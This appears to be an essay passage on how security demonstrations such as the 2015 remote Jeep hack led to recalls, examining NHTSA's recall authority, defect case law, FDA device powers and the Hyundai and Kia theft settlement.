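# Recall powers and available fixes: when security demonstrations lead to repairs, and whether AI has either

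## The claim and the 2015 Jeep recall behind it

In a security demonstration, researchers stage an attack on a real product or system to prove to its maker, a regulator or the public that someone could exploit a weakness in it, usually with the aim of getting it repaired. In one of the best-known cases, in July 2015, two American researchers took control of a moving Jeep from miles away, and within days its maker, Fiat Chrysler, recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. The case has come to support the general claim that such demonstrations led to repairs mainly where an authority could order a remedy and a concrete fix existed. Researchers now stage attacks on AI models too, where either condition may be missing, so it matters whether the claim is true and in what sense.

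### Vulnerability, defect, patch and recall

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone make a system do what its maker or owner did not intend. Whether a product has one is a technical question that a working attack can settle. A defect is a flaw that the law recognises as grounds for requiring a remedy, and not every vulnerability is a defect. The day the Jeep recall became public, the CERT Coordination Center published an entry on the flaw in a public catalogue of software flaws, *Fiat Chrysler Automobiles UConnect allows a vehicle to be remotely controlled* (2015). Fiat Chrysler disputed that the vulnerability was a defect, but not that it existed.

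A patch is a software change that removes a specific vulnerability. A recall is a formal campaign in which a maker notifies the owners of products already sold and repairs, replaces, refunds or disables them. A maker can issue a patch without a recall, as Fiat Chrysler did for a week in July 2015. A recall adds duties, and Timian, who ran the recall office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator), reminded the company that it had 60 days to notify owners and then had to send the agency progress reports for six consecutive quarters.

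### What the demonstration was for

The researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek chose their target with an old argument in mind. *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (Valasek and Miller, 2015) recounts that academics at the University of Washington and the University of California San Diego showed in 2010 that messages injected into a car's internal network could kill the engine and affect the brakes. Critics replied that an attacker would first need to get inside the car, where they could just cut a cable. A year later the same academics did it remotely, but they did not document the attack in detail or identify the car. According to Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015), an academic team that hacked a moving vehicle remotely put less pressure on the industry because it did not name the manufacturer.

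Miller and Valasek publicly named the cars they hacked. In 2013 they used laptops wired into the cars to jerk the steering wheel of a Toyota Prius and disable the brakes of a Ford Escape, GBH (2015) reported. The industry responded as it had in 2010. Toyota said that its concern was hacking from a wireless device outside the vehicle, and that it believed its systems were robust. So the researchers compared the designs of many vehicles, chose the 2014 Jeep Cherokee as a promising target they could afford, and set out to attack an unaltered one from a distance.

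For the public demonstration, the researchers recruited Andy Greenberg, a Wired writer, who drove the Jeep on a highway outside St. Louis knowing that an attack would come but not what form it would take. The music, wipers and air conditioning came on first. Then the transmission cut out and the car slowed to a crawl. IEEE Spectrum's *Hackers Commandeer a Moving Jeep* called the event both staged and a genuine demonstration, which is about right, since the researchers arranged the drive but the attack was real. Doing it in live traffic drew criticism, and Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, urged readers not to let the stunt distract from the message.

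### From the first report to the last repair

Fiat Chrysler knew about the flaw before the researchers did. Its American arm, FCA US (2015), sent NHTSA a chronology that dated the discovery to January 2014, when an outside firm running a security test found that the radio had a communications port open by mistake. The radio accepted commands through that port without checking who had sent them. The radio's supplier, Harman, started on improvements at once. The first went into newly built 2015 models in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models waited another year.

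The company also waited 18 months to tell the regulator. Claims Journal (2015) reported the company's explanation that it had been working on a fix and did not regard the problem as a safety defect. Whether it was a safety defect mattered because American law gives a carmaker five days to report a flaw that poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

Miller and Valasek reported their findings to Fiat Chrysler privately and in stages. In October 2014 they told the company that a service inside the radio was exposed. In March 2015 they reported that they could reprogram a chip in the radio and use it to send any message to the rest of the car, and said they would present the work in August at Black Hat and DEF CON, two hacking conferences. In May they added that the exposed service was reachable over the cellular network as well as over Wi-Fi. *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack* (Levin,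 2015) cites a blog post in which the company acknowledged the contact and said it had lasted about a year.

These dates cast doubt on the company's later defence. Its spokesman said that before July 2015 "the precise means of the demonstrated manipulation was not known". That may be true if "precise means" refers to the finished attack, but by May the researchers had told the company about the unprotected entry point, how an attacker could get through it, and that a stranger could reach it over a phone network.

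On 14 July an internal committee approved free software updates for all affected owners, who would be notified by e-mail and letter. On 15 July the company briefed NHTSA by telephone. It planned to handle the matter with a technical service bulletin (a notice to dealers) and the customer letters. According to Claims Journal, the company said it went to the agency after learning of the researchers' plans for Black Hat. On 16 July the company released the patch. The Los Angeles Times (2015) reported that owners could download and install the software themselves or have a dealer do it for free, and that Miller had tried it and thought it worked.

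The patch seems to have repaired the code soundly, but it was a weak way of reaching a million drivers. According to Dark Reading's *Car Hacking Shifts Into High Gear*, the notice described an improvement to the radio and did not spell out that it was a security fix, so an owner whose radio worked might well ignore it. Cole (2015), in *FCA Recalls 1.4 Million Cars After Jeep Uconnect Hack*, reported that Jeep had said the update was for "nothing in particular".

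NHTSA received the researchers' paper on 20 July, and Wired published its story on 21 July. According to the company, the agency's defects office asked it that day to run the update campaign as a safety recall.

Meanwhile Sprint, which supplied the cellular connection, blocked the open port on its network. It finished a test in one market on 22 July and extended the block nationwide on 23 July (Valasek and Miller put it on the 24th). For cars on the Sprint network, this stopped the attack Wired had just described before Fiat Chrysler had mailed anyone a repair, and owners didn't have to do anything. The block was a mitigation, because the weakness remained in the car's radio. NHTSA warned, as Automotive Fleet reported, that the block might not have reached every vehicle and did not address other ways into the car. Fiat Chrysler estimated that the remaining risk required an attacker within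 about 30 metres and applied only to the roughly 3 percent of owners who subscribed to a mobile hot spot.

On 23 July the committee met again and agreed to a recall, which the company announced the next day. It covered 1,416,376 vehicles, and each owner would get a USB drive with the new software by post. In a second chronology, FCA US (2015) recorded that on 3 August it found the same flaw in certain Jeep Renegades that the first recall had missed. It filed a recall of 7,810 of them on 11 August and announced it on 4 September. *Fiat Chrysler to recall 7,810 SUVs over hacking concerns* (Rukmangadhan, 2015) reported that more than half were still with dealers at the time of the announcement.

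The repair reached the cars slowly. In FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017), the count of completed vehicles rises from 537,305 (38 percent) in the first report to 967,732 at the end of 2015 and 1,397,612 (over 98 percent) in early 2017. The count includes cars that a dealer inspected and found did not need the update. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 24 July 2015 to check the scope of the recall and whether the remedy worked, and closed it the following January. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2016), the agency concluded that the work by Sprint and FCA appeared to have eliminated the vulnerabilities that might let a remote attacker affect vehicle controls. It had reviewed 30 reports from owners who suspected hacking, 26 of them made after the Wired story, and confirmed none.

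### Who caused the recall

The company said that nobody had found a defect and that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution". The standard recall form asks what share of the vehicles have the defect. In FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), which covered 1.4 million vehicles, the company answered zero. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017) changed the figure to 1 percent but kept the sentence denying that the company had determined any defect.

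NHTSA did use the word "defect", describing a "software security defect condition" in its *ODI Resume* (2015) when it opened its inquiry. In September NHTSA (2015) sent the company a list of questions, with daily fines for failing to answer, and defined the "alleged defect" as outsiders' access to vehicle control systems through software vulnerabilities. The agency never made a formal finding, and when it closed the inquiry it noted that this did not amount to finding that no defect existed. The recall therefore went ahead without the company or NHTSA settling whether a security hole that no criminal has used counts as a defect under the vehicle safety statute.

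Accounts of the government's pressure on Fiat Chrysler differ mostly in wording. NHTSA said it had encouraged the recall, according to Carrier Management, and its administrator, Mark Rosekind, said the recall set "an important precedent" for how the agency and the industry would respond to such vulnerabilities. Krisher (2015), in *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles to prevent hacking*, wrote that the wider recall came at the regulators' urging. Claims Journal wrote that the agency "pushed", and Matthews (2015), in *Jeep Hack*, cited a USA Today report that the company had acted under government pressure. The best evidence is the company's own chronology, which it had no reason to invent. The defects office requested a recall on 21 July, and two days later the company agreed to one while still denying any defect. The company complained that the request came even though the cellular block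 had already removed the long-range risk, but according to the dates in the same document, the request came a day before Sprint finished its first test.

NHTSA made a request in this case but never issued an order. If its legal power mattered, it was because the company could anticipate an order.

Valasek and Miller wrote that their attack "forced" the recall. That is a fair description of the whole chain of events, but it leaves out the regulator's role. The company told NHTSA about the flaw in calls on 15 and 17 July, and its chronology contains no sign that the agency asked for a recall on either call. NHTSA made that request after receiving the researchers' paper, on the day the story ran. The demonstration therefore most likely prompted NHTSA to ask for a recall, and that request prompted the company to act. The evidence for this is timing alone, which cannot separate the effect of the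 paper from that of the headlines.

The patch came out five days before both the Wired story and the request, so neither can have prompted it. The approaching Black Hat conference is a more likely cause. The company could reply that it had been preparing the update since early 2014 and released it when it was ready. The chronology doesn't rule that out, though it is suspicious that an 18-month project finished three weeks before the conference. The regulator seems to have helped the fix reach more vehicles. By Krisher's figures, the first campaign was to cover 471,000 vehicles. Under the recall, which covered about a million more, owners received the update on a drive in the mail instead of having to download it, and anyone could check the progress in quarterly reports. It is unknown how many owners would have installed the patch without these measures.

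Fiat Chrysler was also in an unusually weak position that week. NHTSA had been considering punishment for its handling of earlier recalls, and days later the company agreed to a $105 million penalty and, as the agency noted in a separate NHTSA's *ODI Resume*|

Fiat Chrysler admitted that it had violated the law. A company in that situation has reasons to agree to a regulator's request that another carmaker might lack. NHTSA was also under pressure. The Transportation Department's inspector general had just criticised it for slow recalls, and two senators introduced a bill on car security the day the Wired story appeared. An industry analyst told Carrier Management that much of the company's quick response could be public relations. The Jeep recall is good evidence that a regulator's request can turn a little-publicised patch into a full recall, but weak evidence of how much the legal power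 contributes by itself.

### The claim as an argument

Set out in steps, the claim runs as follows.

1. A demonstration does not by itself make a maker bear the cost of repair.
2. An authority that can order a remedy changes that.
3. An authority can order only a remedy that exists.
4. So demonstrations lead to repair mainly where both conditions hold.

The first premise is about money. After the recall, Miller asked on Twitter, as quoted in eWeek's *Fiat Chrysler Recalling 1.4 Million Autos Over Remote Hacking Fears*, "I wonder what is cheaper, designing secure cars or doing recalls?" A maker that expects no recall doesn't have that cost to weigh, and may find it cheapest to do little. The Jeep case supports the premise only in part. Owners got no repair during nine months of private reports, but Fiat Chrysler then released a patch before the regulator had asked for anything. A defender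 of the premise could reply that the patch left much of the work to owners, or that the company already had the law in mind when it called NHTSA on 15 July. Both replies are reasonable, but they make the premise harder to test.

The second premise concerns recall authority, a public body's legal power to order a recall when the maker will not start one. That power is one of several enforcement levers, or legal means of pressuring a maker to act. Fines for late reporting are another, and Fiat Chrysler faced both in July 2015. If the fines were the main reason for the Jeep recall, the premise is too narrow.

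The third premise depends on what counts as a remedy. An available fix is one that exists, can be delivered to the products in use and can be shown to remove the demonstrated weakness. The Jeep patch met all three conditions. Where no patch exists, a regulator may still be able to demand a refund or have the product disabled.

The word "mainly" makes the conclusion ambiguous between three claims. In what follows, A stands for an authority that can order a remedy, F for an available fix, and R for a repair that follows a demonstration.

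On the necessity reading, a security demonstration leads to a repair only if an authority has recall powers and a fix is available. This is the boldest version of the claim and the easiest to refute, since one clear repair in a field without such an authority would refute it. In the same month as the Jeep recall, General Motors patched a server for its OnStar phone app by the morning after it learned of an attack, according to Claims Journal. That repair does not refute the necessity reading, because NHTSA regulates General Motors too.

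On the sufficiency reading, R follows whenever A and F both hold. The Jeep case seems to confirm this if one starts in July 2015, but less so if one starts a year earlier. In July 2014, NHTSA already had its powers and new cars were already getting improvements that closed the port, yet the older cars were left unchanged. A defender could reply that the agency did not know about the flaw, or that the software was not yet ready for the older radios. The company's chronology does not settle whether the software was ready. If the agency did not know, then authority and a fix are not enough unless someone brings the flaw to the agency's attention, which a demonstration can do.

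On the third reading, A and F each make R more likely and, when it happens, faster. In symbols, P(R | A, F) is greater than both P(R | A, not F) and P(R | F, not A). Individual counterexamples do not refute this reading, which makes it more plausible than the others but also harder to test. A single success cannot establish it, so the Jeep case, in which Fiat Chrysler went from its first call to NHTSA to a recall in eight days, has to be compared with demonstrations in fields where one condition was missing.

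## What recall authority is and where it stops

The claim's first condition is an authority that can order a remedy. For cars sold in the United States, that authority is NHTSA, whose power comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The power is broad, but NHTSA can use it against a weakness only after deciding that the weakness is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk.

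### From a defect to an order

*Title 49* of the U.S. Code defines a defect almost circularly: the term "includes any defect in performance, construction, a component, or material". It defines "motor vehicle safety" more specifically, as performance that protects the public against unreasonable risk of accidents arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when an accident happens. NHTSA cannot order a recall over a radio that loses its presets, even if the radio is defective.

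Section 30118 sets out how an investigation becomes an order.

1. NHTSA makes an initial decision that a vehicle contains a safety-related defect. It must tell the maker immediately, hand over the information behind the decision and publish a notice.
2. The maker may argue that there is no defect, or that the defect does not affect safety. Any other interested person may also present evidence, which would include a security researcher.
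3. NHTSA makes a final decision. If it finds a safety-related defect, it must order the maker to notify owners, purchasers and dealers and to remedy the defect.

At the third step the U.S. Code uses the word "shall", so an agency that has found a safety-related defect must order a remedy. Its discretion comes earlier, when it decides whether to investigate and what to conclude.

The maker then chooses whether to repair the vehicle, replace it with an equivalent one, or refund the price less depreciation. The remedy is free unless the first buyer bought the vehicle more than 15 years earlier. If the maker chooses repair but does not fix the vehicle adequately within a reasonable time, it must replace the vehicle or refund the price. Under the U.S. Code, failure to repair the vehicle within 60 days of the owner bringing it in counts as evidence of unreasonable delay.

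These rules contradict the third premise of the claim, that an authority can order only a remedy that exists. If nobody knows how to repair a car, its maker still owes the owner another car or a refund. An available fix still matters in practice because a software update costs far less than buying back a fleet, so a maker will resist it less. The statute also gives makers time when a repair is not ready. The notice to owners must state the earliest date on which parts and facilities should be available, and the 60 days do not run for a car brought in before that date.

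### The cost of refusing

A maker that disagrees with an order can refuse to comply and let the government sue. Judge Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, explained that the court then decides afresh whether there is a defect, which the government has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence. While the suit is pending, NHTSA can order a provisional notice under the U.S. Code's *Provisional notification and civil actions to enforce*, telling owners that the government has found a defect and that the maker is contesting the finding.

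If the maker loses, it may owe a civil penalty on top of the recall. The U.S. Code sets the maximum at $21,000 per violation, counts each vehicle as a separate violation, and caps the total for a related series of violations at $105 million. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* adjusts both figures for inflation, and in August 2026 they were $27,874 and $139,356,994.

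At the set penalty per vehicle, a maker reaches the cap at about 5,000 vehicles, and each further unrepaired car adds nothing to the fine. For a fleet the size of the Jeep recall, today's maximum comes to about $98 a car. In July 2015 the cap was $35 million, or about $25 a car. A maker that looked only at the fine might find it cheaper to refuse an expensive repair. But the cap applies separately to each related series of violations, which is presumably how Fiat Chrysler could agree to a $105 million penalty over many earlier recalls.

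A court can order a maker that refuses a recall to carry it out anyway. Once the maker has notified its dealers of the defect, they may not deliver affected new vehicles until the vehicles are repaired, and large rental companies face a similar ban. For a model still in production, the ban on deliveries could hurt the maker more than the fine.

### Why makers call recalls voluntary

NHTSA rarely has to order a recall, and makers describe nearly all recalls as voluntary. They are voluntary only in the sense that no order came first. Under section 30118(c), a maker that learns of a defect and decides in good faith that it relates to safety must notify NHTSA and the owners, and must then provide the same free remedy as it would under an order. The voluntary part is mostly the maker's decision that the defect exists, and a maker that wants to avoid a fight can run the recall while denying that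 there is a defect, as Fiat Chrysler did.

Both sides have reasons to avoid a formal order, as the first case to reach an appeals court shows. In September 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader wrote to NHTSA's predecessor about an injury caused by a broken wheel on a General Motors pickup truck. In October 1969 General Motors offered "as a matter of customer relations" to replace the wheels on about 50,000 trucks that carried campers or other special bodies, and expected the agency to close its investigation in return. The agency accepted but kept its right to go further, and in November 1970 it directed the company to notify the owners of the remaining trucks. General Motors refused. The government won in the trial court in 1974, but in 1975, nearly seven years after Nader's letter, Leventhal's court sent the case back for more fact-finding.

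A regulator facing such delays has good reason to accept a voluntary campaign, and a maker that runs one avoids a public finding that private plaintiffs could cite against it. Counting only formal orders would therefore badly understate the effect of the power. That effect is also hard to measure, because outsiders cannot tell a campaign the maker would have run anyway from one it ran for fear of an order.

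### How many vehicles come in

A recall gives owners a right to a repair, but they still have to bring the car in. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2011 that manufacturers had completed about 65 percent of repairs on average in passenger-vehicle recalls from 2000 to 2008. The Jeep recall had a completion rate of over 98 percent.

The replacement rate was much lower for the pickup wheels. By May 1974 General Motors had replaced about 66,270 of them under its 1969 offer. The offer covered 50,000 trucks with roughly four such wheels each, or about 200,000 wheels, so around a third had been replaced after more than four years. This is a rough estimate, and the offer was a settlement whose letters to owners did not admit any defect. Leventhal thought those letters might have led owners of trucks without campers to believe that their wheels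 were safe.

Congress has since tried to raise completion rates. A recall notice must clearly describe the defect and its risk and state that the remedy is free. If too few vehicles come in, NHTSA can order a second notice, and after that further notices or extra steps to find owners. Since 2021, makers have had to file reports for eight quarters and then three annual reports, and NHTSA has had to publish completion rates every year. None of these measures requires owners to bring their vehicles in. For software, completion depends heavily on whether the maker can deliver the repair remotely.

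### What makes a risk unreasonable

The legal test comes largely from lawsuits over General Motors vehicles in the 1970s. In the wheel case, known as *Wheels*, Leventhal held that a vehicle or part is defective if a significant number of them fail in normal use, and he counted abuse by owners as normal use where the maker could reasonably foresee it. Ordinary ageing and wear do not count, and a maker can defend itself by proving that the abuse was gross and unforeseeable. General Motors had argued that owners broke the wheels by overloading their trucks, and that only failures within the limits in the owner's manual should count. Leventhal rejected that limit, and also rejected the trial court's view that a large number of failures proved a defect whatever the cause.

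In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the federal trial court in Washington took a "significant" number of failures to mean any number that is more than trivial, even if it is not a substantial share of the vehicles. Once the government has shown that many failures, the burden shifts to the maker. On the word "unreasonable", Leventhal drew on the Senate hearings to call for a "commonsense" balancing of safety against cost. For example, brakes wear out, and no law could sensibly require a maker to build brakes that never need attention.

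General Motors tried to use that balancing in the next case, *Carburetors*. A badly fitted plug could fall out of a carburettor and spill petrol into the engine, and the company knew of at least 665 fires. It conceded the defect but denied that the risk was unreasonable. It argued that many or most of the failures and injuries had already happened, since time had passed and fewer of the cars were still on the road. Its analyst expected at most three more injuries. In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Wright (1977) accepted that forecast for the sake of argument but still ruled against the company. He wrote that even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries was unreasonably large when the hazard was as grave as a sudden engine fire. He also noted that the agency had held off some seven years earlier because the company had forecast declining failures, and that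 those forecasts had proved wrong.

The D.C. Circuit had ruled similarly that June in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, known as *Pitman Arms* after a steering part whose failure made drivers lose control. The majority thought the government should have won without a trial. Leventhal disagreed and would have sent the question of risk back for a new trial.

In these cases, courts usually decide whether a defect exists by counting past failures. Whether the defect relates to safety is a separate question that depends on the harm it could cause in the future, and a small chance of harm is enough if the harm would be severe enough.

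### Vulnerabilities nobody has exploited

The second question is easier to apply to a security vulnerability than the first. If a stranger can disable a car's brakes from another city, the possible harm is at least as grave as that from an engine fire. But until a criminal does it, there are no failures to count, and the misuse that *Wheels* required makers to foresee was misuse by owners.

NHTSA tried to close this gap in 2016. Its April draft, published for comment as NHTSA (2016), treated software as vehicle equipment and listed five factors for judging whether a vulnerability poses an unreasonable risk:

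- how much time has passed since someone discovered it
- how much expertise an attacker needs
- how accessible knowledge of the underlying system is
- how long an attacker's window of opportunity lasts
- how specialised the necessary equipment is

NHTSA added that it could consider the probability of an attack even if nobody had documented one, since "it is foreseeable that hackers will try to exploit" such weaknesses. The agency might find a defect requiring a recall if an entry point such as Wi-Fi or the entertainment system gave remote access to steering, brakes or acceleration, a description that fits the 2015 Jeep almost exactly.

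The agency dropped the five factors from the final version, NHTSA (2016). After receiving 35 comments, some of which asked for more review of the cybersecurity material, it limited the document to automated safety technologies and left cybersecurity to later guidance, though it maintained that cybersecurity was still within its authority. It also kept the statement that when engineers know the cause of a hazard in software, a defect exists whether or not anything has failed. This matters for weaknesses that no one has exploited. The agency added that a manufacturer's failure to provide secure updates may itself be a defect if it creates a safety risk.

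The statement about known causes has less legal support than the bulletin suggests. NHTSA cites *Wheels*, where Leventhal held that the government could prove a defect from the record of failures without identifying the engineering cause. That holding does not establish that a known cause makes such a record unnecessary. The government had reports of 436 failed wheels in that case, and of hundreds of fires in *Carburetors*. NHTSA's reading is still sensible for a statute meant to prevent injuries, and Wright's opinion supports it in spirit. But a manufacturer could contest it, and NHTSA states in the bulletin that the document does not have the force of law.

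### How recall authority differs from its neighbours

Accounts of security cases often confuse recall authority with several other public and private powers that can push a maker towards a repair. The weakest of these is the advisory. When the CERT Coordination Center published its entry on the Jeep flaw, it alerted owners to the danger but did not oblige Fiat Chrysler to act.

A safety standard binds makers to a minimum level of performance for vehicles or equipment, and NHTSA can order a recall of vehicles that fall short. But an agency has to write the standard first, and it can do that only for hazards it has thought of. NHTSA's power to order recalls for defects applies even where no standard exists, so it is better suited to a weakness that researchers have just discovered.

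Under an approval system, a maker must satisfy a regulator before it can sell a product. American carmakers instead certify their own vehicles. In 2016 the Department of Transportation raised the idea of approval for automated vehicles, presenting it as an additional authority and a possible departure from the current system, according to Dykema's law firm alert *U.S. DOT/NHTSA Issues Federal Highly Automated Vehicle Policy* (2016). Recall authority is still needed even where products need approval. The Environmental Protection Agency certified a class of 1975 Chrysler vehicles as meeting emission standards, found in later tests that they did not, and ordered a recall, which the court upheld in ELR's *Chrysler Corp. v. EPA* (1980).

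Fines punish a past violation, such as reporting a defect late. They may persuade a maker to behave better next time, but a maker can pay one and leave the cars as they are. A private lawsuit usually ends in money too, and a plaintiff normally needs to have suffered some loss, which is a problem when nobody has yet exploited the weakness. The recall statute preserves other rights and remedies under federal and state law, including such suits, and meeting a federal safety standard does not exempt a maker from liability at common law.

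### Why NHTSA came to rely on recalls

Congress created the vehicle safety programme mainly to write standards. The original House and Senate bills did not mention defect notices. Senator Walter Mondale proposed them by amendment in April 1966, after evidence emerged that carmakers were hiding defects or describing the repairs as unspecified "improvements". Yet recalls became a large part of the agency's work. The law professor Jerry Mashaw and the lawyer David Harfst tried to explain the change in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990).

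Their explanation centres on the courts. A standard that forces makers to adopt new technology rests on predictions about equipment that may barely exist, and in the 1970s the agency struggled to supply the evidence that judges demanded for those predictions. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back the agency's rule on airbags and other automatic restraints because the specification for the test dummy was not objective enough. In 1978 another appeals court struck down central parts of the agency's standard for truck brakes. Recalls did better in court because judges were used to deciding whether a maker had sold a faulty product. Congress also pushed the agency from standards towards recalls. A 1974 act stopped it from requiring the unpopular device that prevented a car from starting until its occupants had buckled up, and made carmakers repair defects for free.

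Mashaw and Harfst regretted the change because they thought the evidence that standards save lives was much better than the evidence for recalls. The legal record fits their account only roughly, since the government had difficulty in *Wheels* and lost the 1987 case over brakes that locked. Still, their argument helps explain why a staged attack suited the agency so well in 2015. Researchers who take control of a specific car model have identified a fault in a product already on the road, and recall authority exists to deal with such faults. The same attack would provide much weaker support for a general standard on car security, because NHTSA would have to show what every maker can achieve and at what cost.

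### Medical devices as a second example

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order recalls of medical devices, but its threshold differs from the one for cars. Under section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency must find a reasonable probability that a device would cause death or serious harm to health. It then orders the maker to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals and hospitals to stop using it. After offering the maker a hearing, the agency can expand the order to require a recall. As with cars, makers start nearly all device recalls themselves.

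A device recall does not always lead to a repair. A separate provision, section 518(b), lets the FDA order repair, replacement or a refund, but only if it finds, among other things, reasonable grounds to believe the maker fell short of the state of the art when it designed or built the device. A maker could defend an old device by arguing that nobody designed against network attacks at the time. NHTSA does not need such a finding, and in *Wheels* Leventhal rejected the idea that common-law fault should control what counts as a defect.

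Congress added cybersecurity powers in section 524B, which took effect in March 2023. A company seeking permission to sell a device that contains software and can connect to the internet must now submit a plan for finding and handling vulnerabilities after sale. It must also have processes for releasing patches, on a regular cycle and urgently for critical vulnerabilities, and list the device's software components. The FDA can refuse an application that doesn't meet these requirements.

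The 2023 powers therefore address the claim's second condition, an available fix, as well as its first. Recall authority applies whether or not there is a practical way to repair the product. Section 524B requires a maker to be able to deliver patches before it can sell a device. It covers only applications submitted since the law took effect, so a hospital may go on using an older device whose maker never planned for updates.

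### The Hyundai and Kia thefts

Both of the claim's conditions seemed to hold in a case that NHTSA declined to treat as a recall. For about a decade, Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, an electronic lock that stops the engine from starting unless it recognises the key. A thief could pull off the steering column cover, remove the ignition lock and turn what remained with the plug of a USB cable. Videos of the method spread on social media from 2021, and thefts rose steeply in many cities. The videos were not typical security demonstrations, because their makers wanted attention more than a repair, but they proved the weakness to a wider audience than a conference talk could reach.

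In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update, which NHTSA said covered about 8.3 million vehicles. It made the alarm sound for longer and stopped a locked car from starting without a key in the ignition. By then the agency knew of at least 14 crashes and eight deaths linked to the thefts. In April a group of state attorneys general asked it to order a recall, and in June it declined. It had not determined that the problem was a safety defect or a breach of a standard. It explained that the federal standard on theft protection does not require an immobiliser and that the danger arose from criminal conduct. Canada has required immobilisers in new cars since 2007.

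The refusal is hard to reconcile with the reasoning of 2016. The weakness looks about as bad as possible on most of the five draft factors, because an attacker needed only a cable and a few minutes with a parked car, no expertise was required, and the instructions were public. Eight deaths are also more than Wright thought sufficient in *Carburetors*. The involvement of a criminal can't explain the difference by itself, since any malicious attack on a Jeep would also have been a crime.

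NHTSA's position has a reasonable defence. The Jeep attack interfered with a car while its driver was using it, whereas the Hyundais and Kias worked as designed until someone broke into them, and the deaths came from how thieves drove. If being easy to steal counted as a safety defect, it would be hard to say where the duty ended, and an agency might well prefer to address theft by amending the standard. The abandoned draft was not binding. Still, the agency made a choice, because the statutory phrase "unreasonable risk" could have supported either answer.

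So besides having recall authority, a regulator must be willing to classify the particular weakness as a defect. Someone who reads the claim as giving sufficient conditions for a repair could say that the first condition failed here, because NHTSA had no power over something it did not consider a defect. But then we could not tell whether the condition held until the regulator had decided.

The case also poses a problem for the view that repairs require a recall, because owners got a repair without one, though it was incomplete. Some cars could not take the software, and their owners were left with steering-wheel locks. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research body funded by insurers, reported in 2024 that the update had cut theft claims by more than half, but thieves still stole some of the updated cars.

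The states obtained a stronger remedy. In December 2025, after an investigation under state consumer protection law, the attorneys general of 35 states announced a settlement with Hyundai and Kia. The companies agreed to fit a zinc-reinforced sleeve around the ignition cylinder for free, including on cars that already had the software, and to put immobilisers in all the new cars they sell in the United States. Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, estimated that the repairs could cost more than $500 million, several times the largest penalty NHTSA could impose for a single series of violations. State consumer law does not confer recall authority, but enforcing it led to a physical repair two and a half years after NHTSA had declined to require one. Because the campaign is not a federal recall, the companies do not have to send NHTSA quarterly reports on it, and the federal ban on renting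 out unrepaired cars does not apply.

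## What counts as an available fix

The Hyundai and Kia update was only a partial repair, so it is hard to answer yes or no when asked whether car owners had a fix available. Five narrower questions are easier to answer.

1. Does the remedy exist, or does the maker only plan to develop one?
2. Can it reach the products people already own?
3. Does it cover the whole weakness, or only the exploit the researchers happened to show?
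4. Can someone other than the maker verify that it works?
5. Who pays for it?

The first four questions define an available fix. The fifth, about payment, is separate because an expensive remedy still exists, but payment often decides whether anyone uses it. All five answers should describe the situation on the day of the demonstration. If later events counted, every repair would count as proof that a fix had been available, and the claim would be true by definition.

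### Scoring the Jeep remedy

The Jeep software existed. Fiat Chrysler released it on 16 July 2015, before the public demonstration.

The software fix could reach cars in use, but slowly, because owners or dealers had to install it from a USB drive. In *Unhacking the hack* (2015), Stellantis North America wrote that it issued the recall to make more owners aware of the software and speed its spread. Mailing USB drives also created a new risk. In *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits* (March 2016), the FBI and NHTSA warned that a criminal could mail owners a drive carrying malicious software.

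Whether the remedy covered the whole weakness depends on how one describes the weakness. The update closed the open port that Miller and Valasek had used in 2015, but the car's internal network still accepted forged messages once an attacker was inside, so another way in could be just as dangerous. A year later, they sent false messages over the same Jeep's internal network and made it turn sharply at speed, which they could do only below about 5 mph in 2015 (Fowler, 2016, *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method*). Fiat Chrysler replied that they had shown no new way in from a distance and that its earlier fixes ruled out a remote version, which the researchers disputed. Miller's *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019) stressed code signing, which lets a car's computers check that their software is genuine.

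Outsiders verified the update. Valasek and Miller scanned a car on 26 July and found eight open ports with the old software and none with the new, but they did not study the patch in depth. NHTSA relied on a fuller check by a third party, which evaluated the system's security and tested whether the changes had broken anything else.

Fiat Chrysler paid for the software, and FCA US promised to reimburse owners who had already paid for the repair. The Jeep remedy therefore does well on every question except coverage, where the answer is a qualified yes.

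### Why a ready solution matters to government

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments act on some subjects and neglect others that seem just as serious. He interviewed officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on American health and transport policy. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop largely separately, and that government is most likely to act when all three come together.

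A crisis or a striking statistic draws attention to a problem. Specialists work on proposals for years, often before anyone in power wants them, and the proposals that survive tend to be technically feasible and affordable. Politics includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Kingdon used the term "policy window" for the moment when problems, proposals and politics can come together. The window usually closes quickly, so someone who starts looking for a solution when it opens may be too late.

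A security demonstration reveals a problem, and its headlines create some of the political pressure to fix it, but the demonstration seldom provides the fix. The joint warning of March 2016 lists NHTSA's reasons for considering the Jeep flaw an unreasonable risk: an attacker could control critical systems, a huge number of vehicles were exposed, and the researchers were about to publish most of their work. These reasons all concern the problem, but the software fix was also already out when NHTSA asked for a recall, so the agency could request something specific that the company was able to do. Without the software, NHTSA would have had to wait for it or ask for replacements and refunds on 1.4 million vehicles, which any carmaker would have fought.

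Kingdon wrote about national agendas rather than an agency's decision about one product. His account is also easy to fit to events afterwards, since one can nearly always find something that was missing when government failed to act. It explains how a ready fix could matter but does not prove that it did in any given case.

### The OnStar flaw and the cost of reaching old cars

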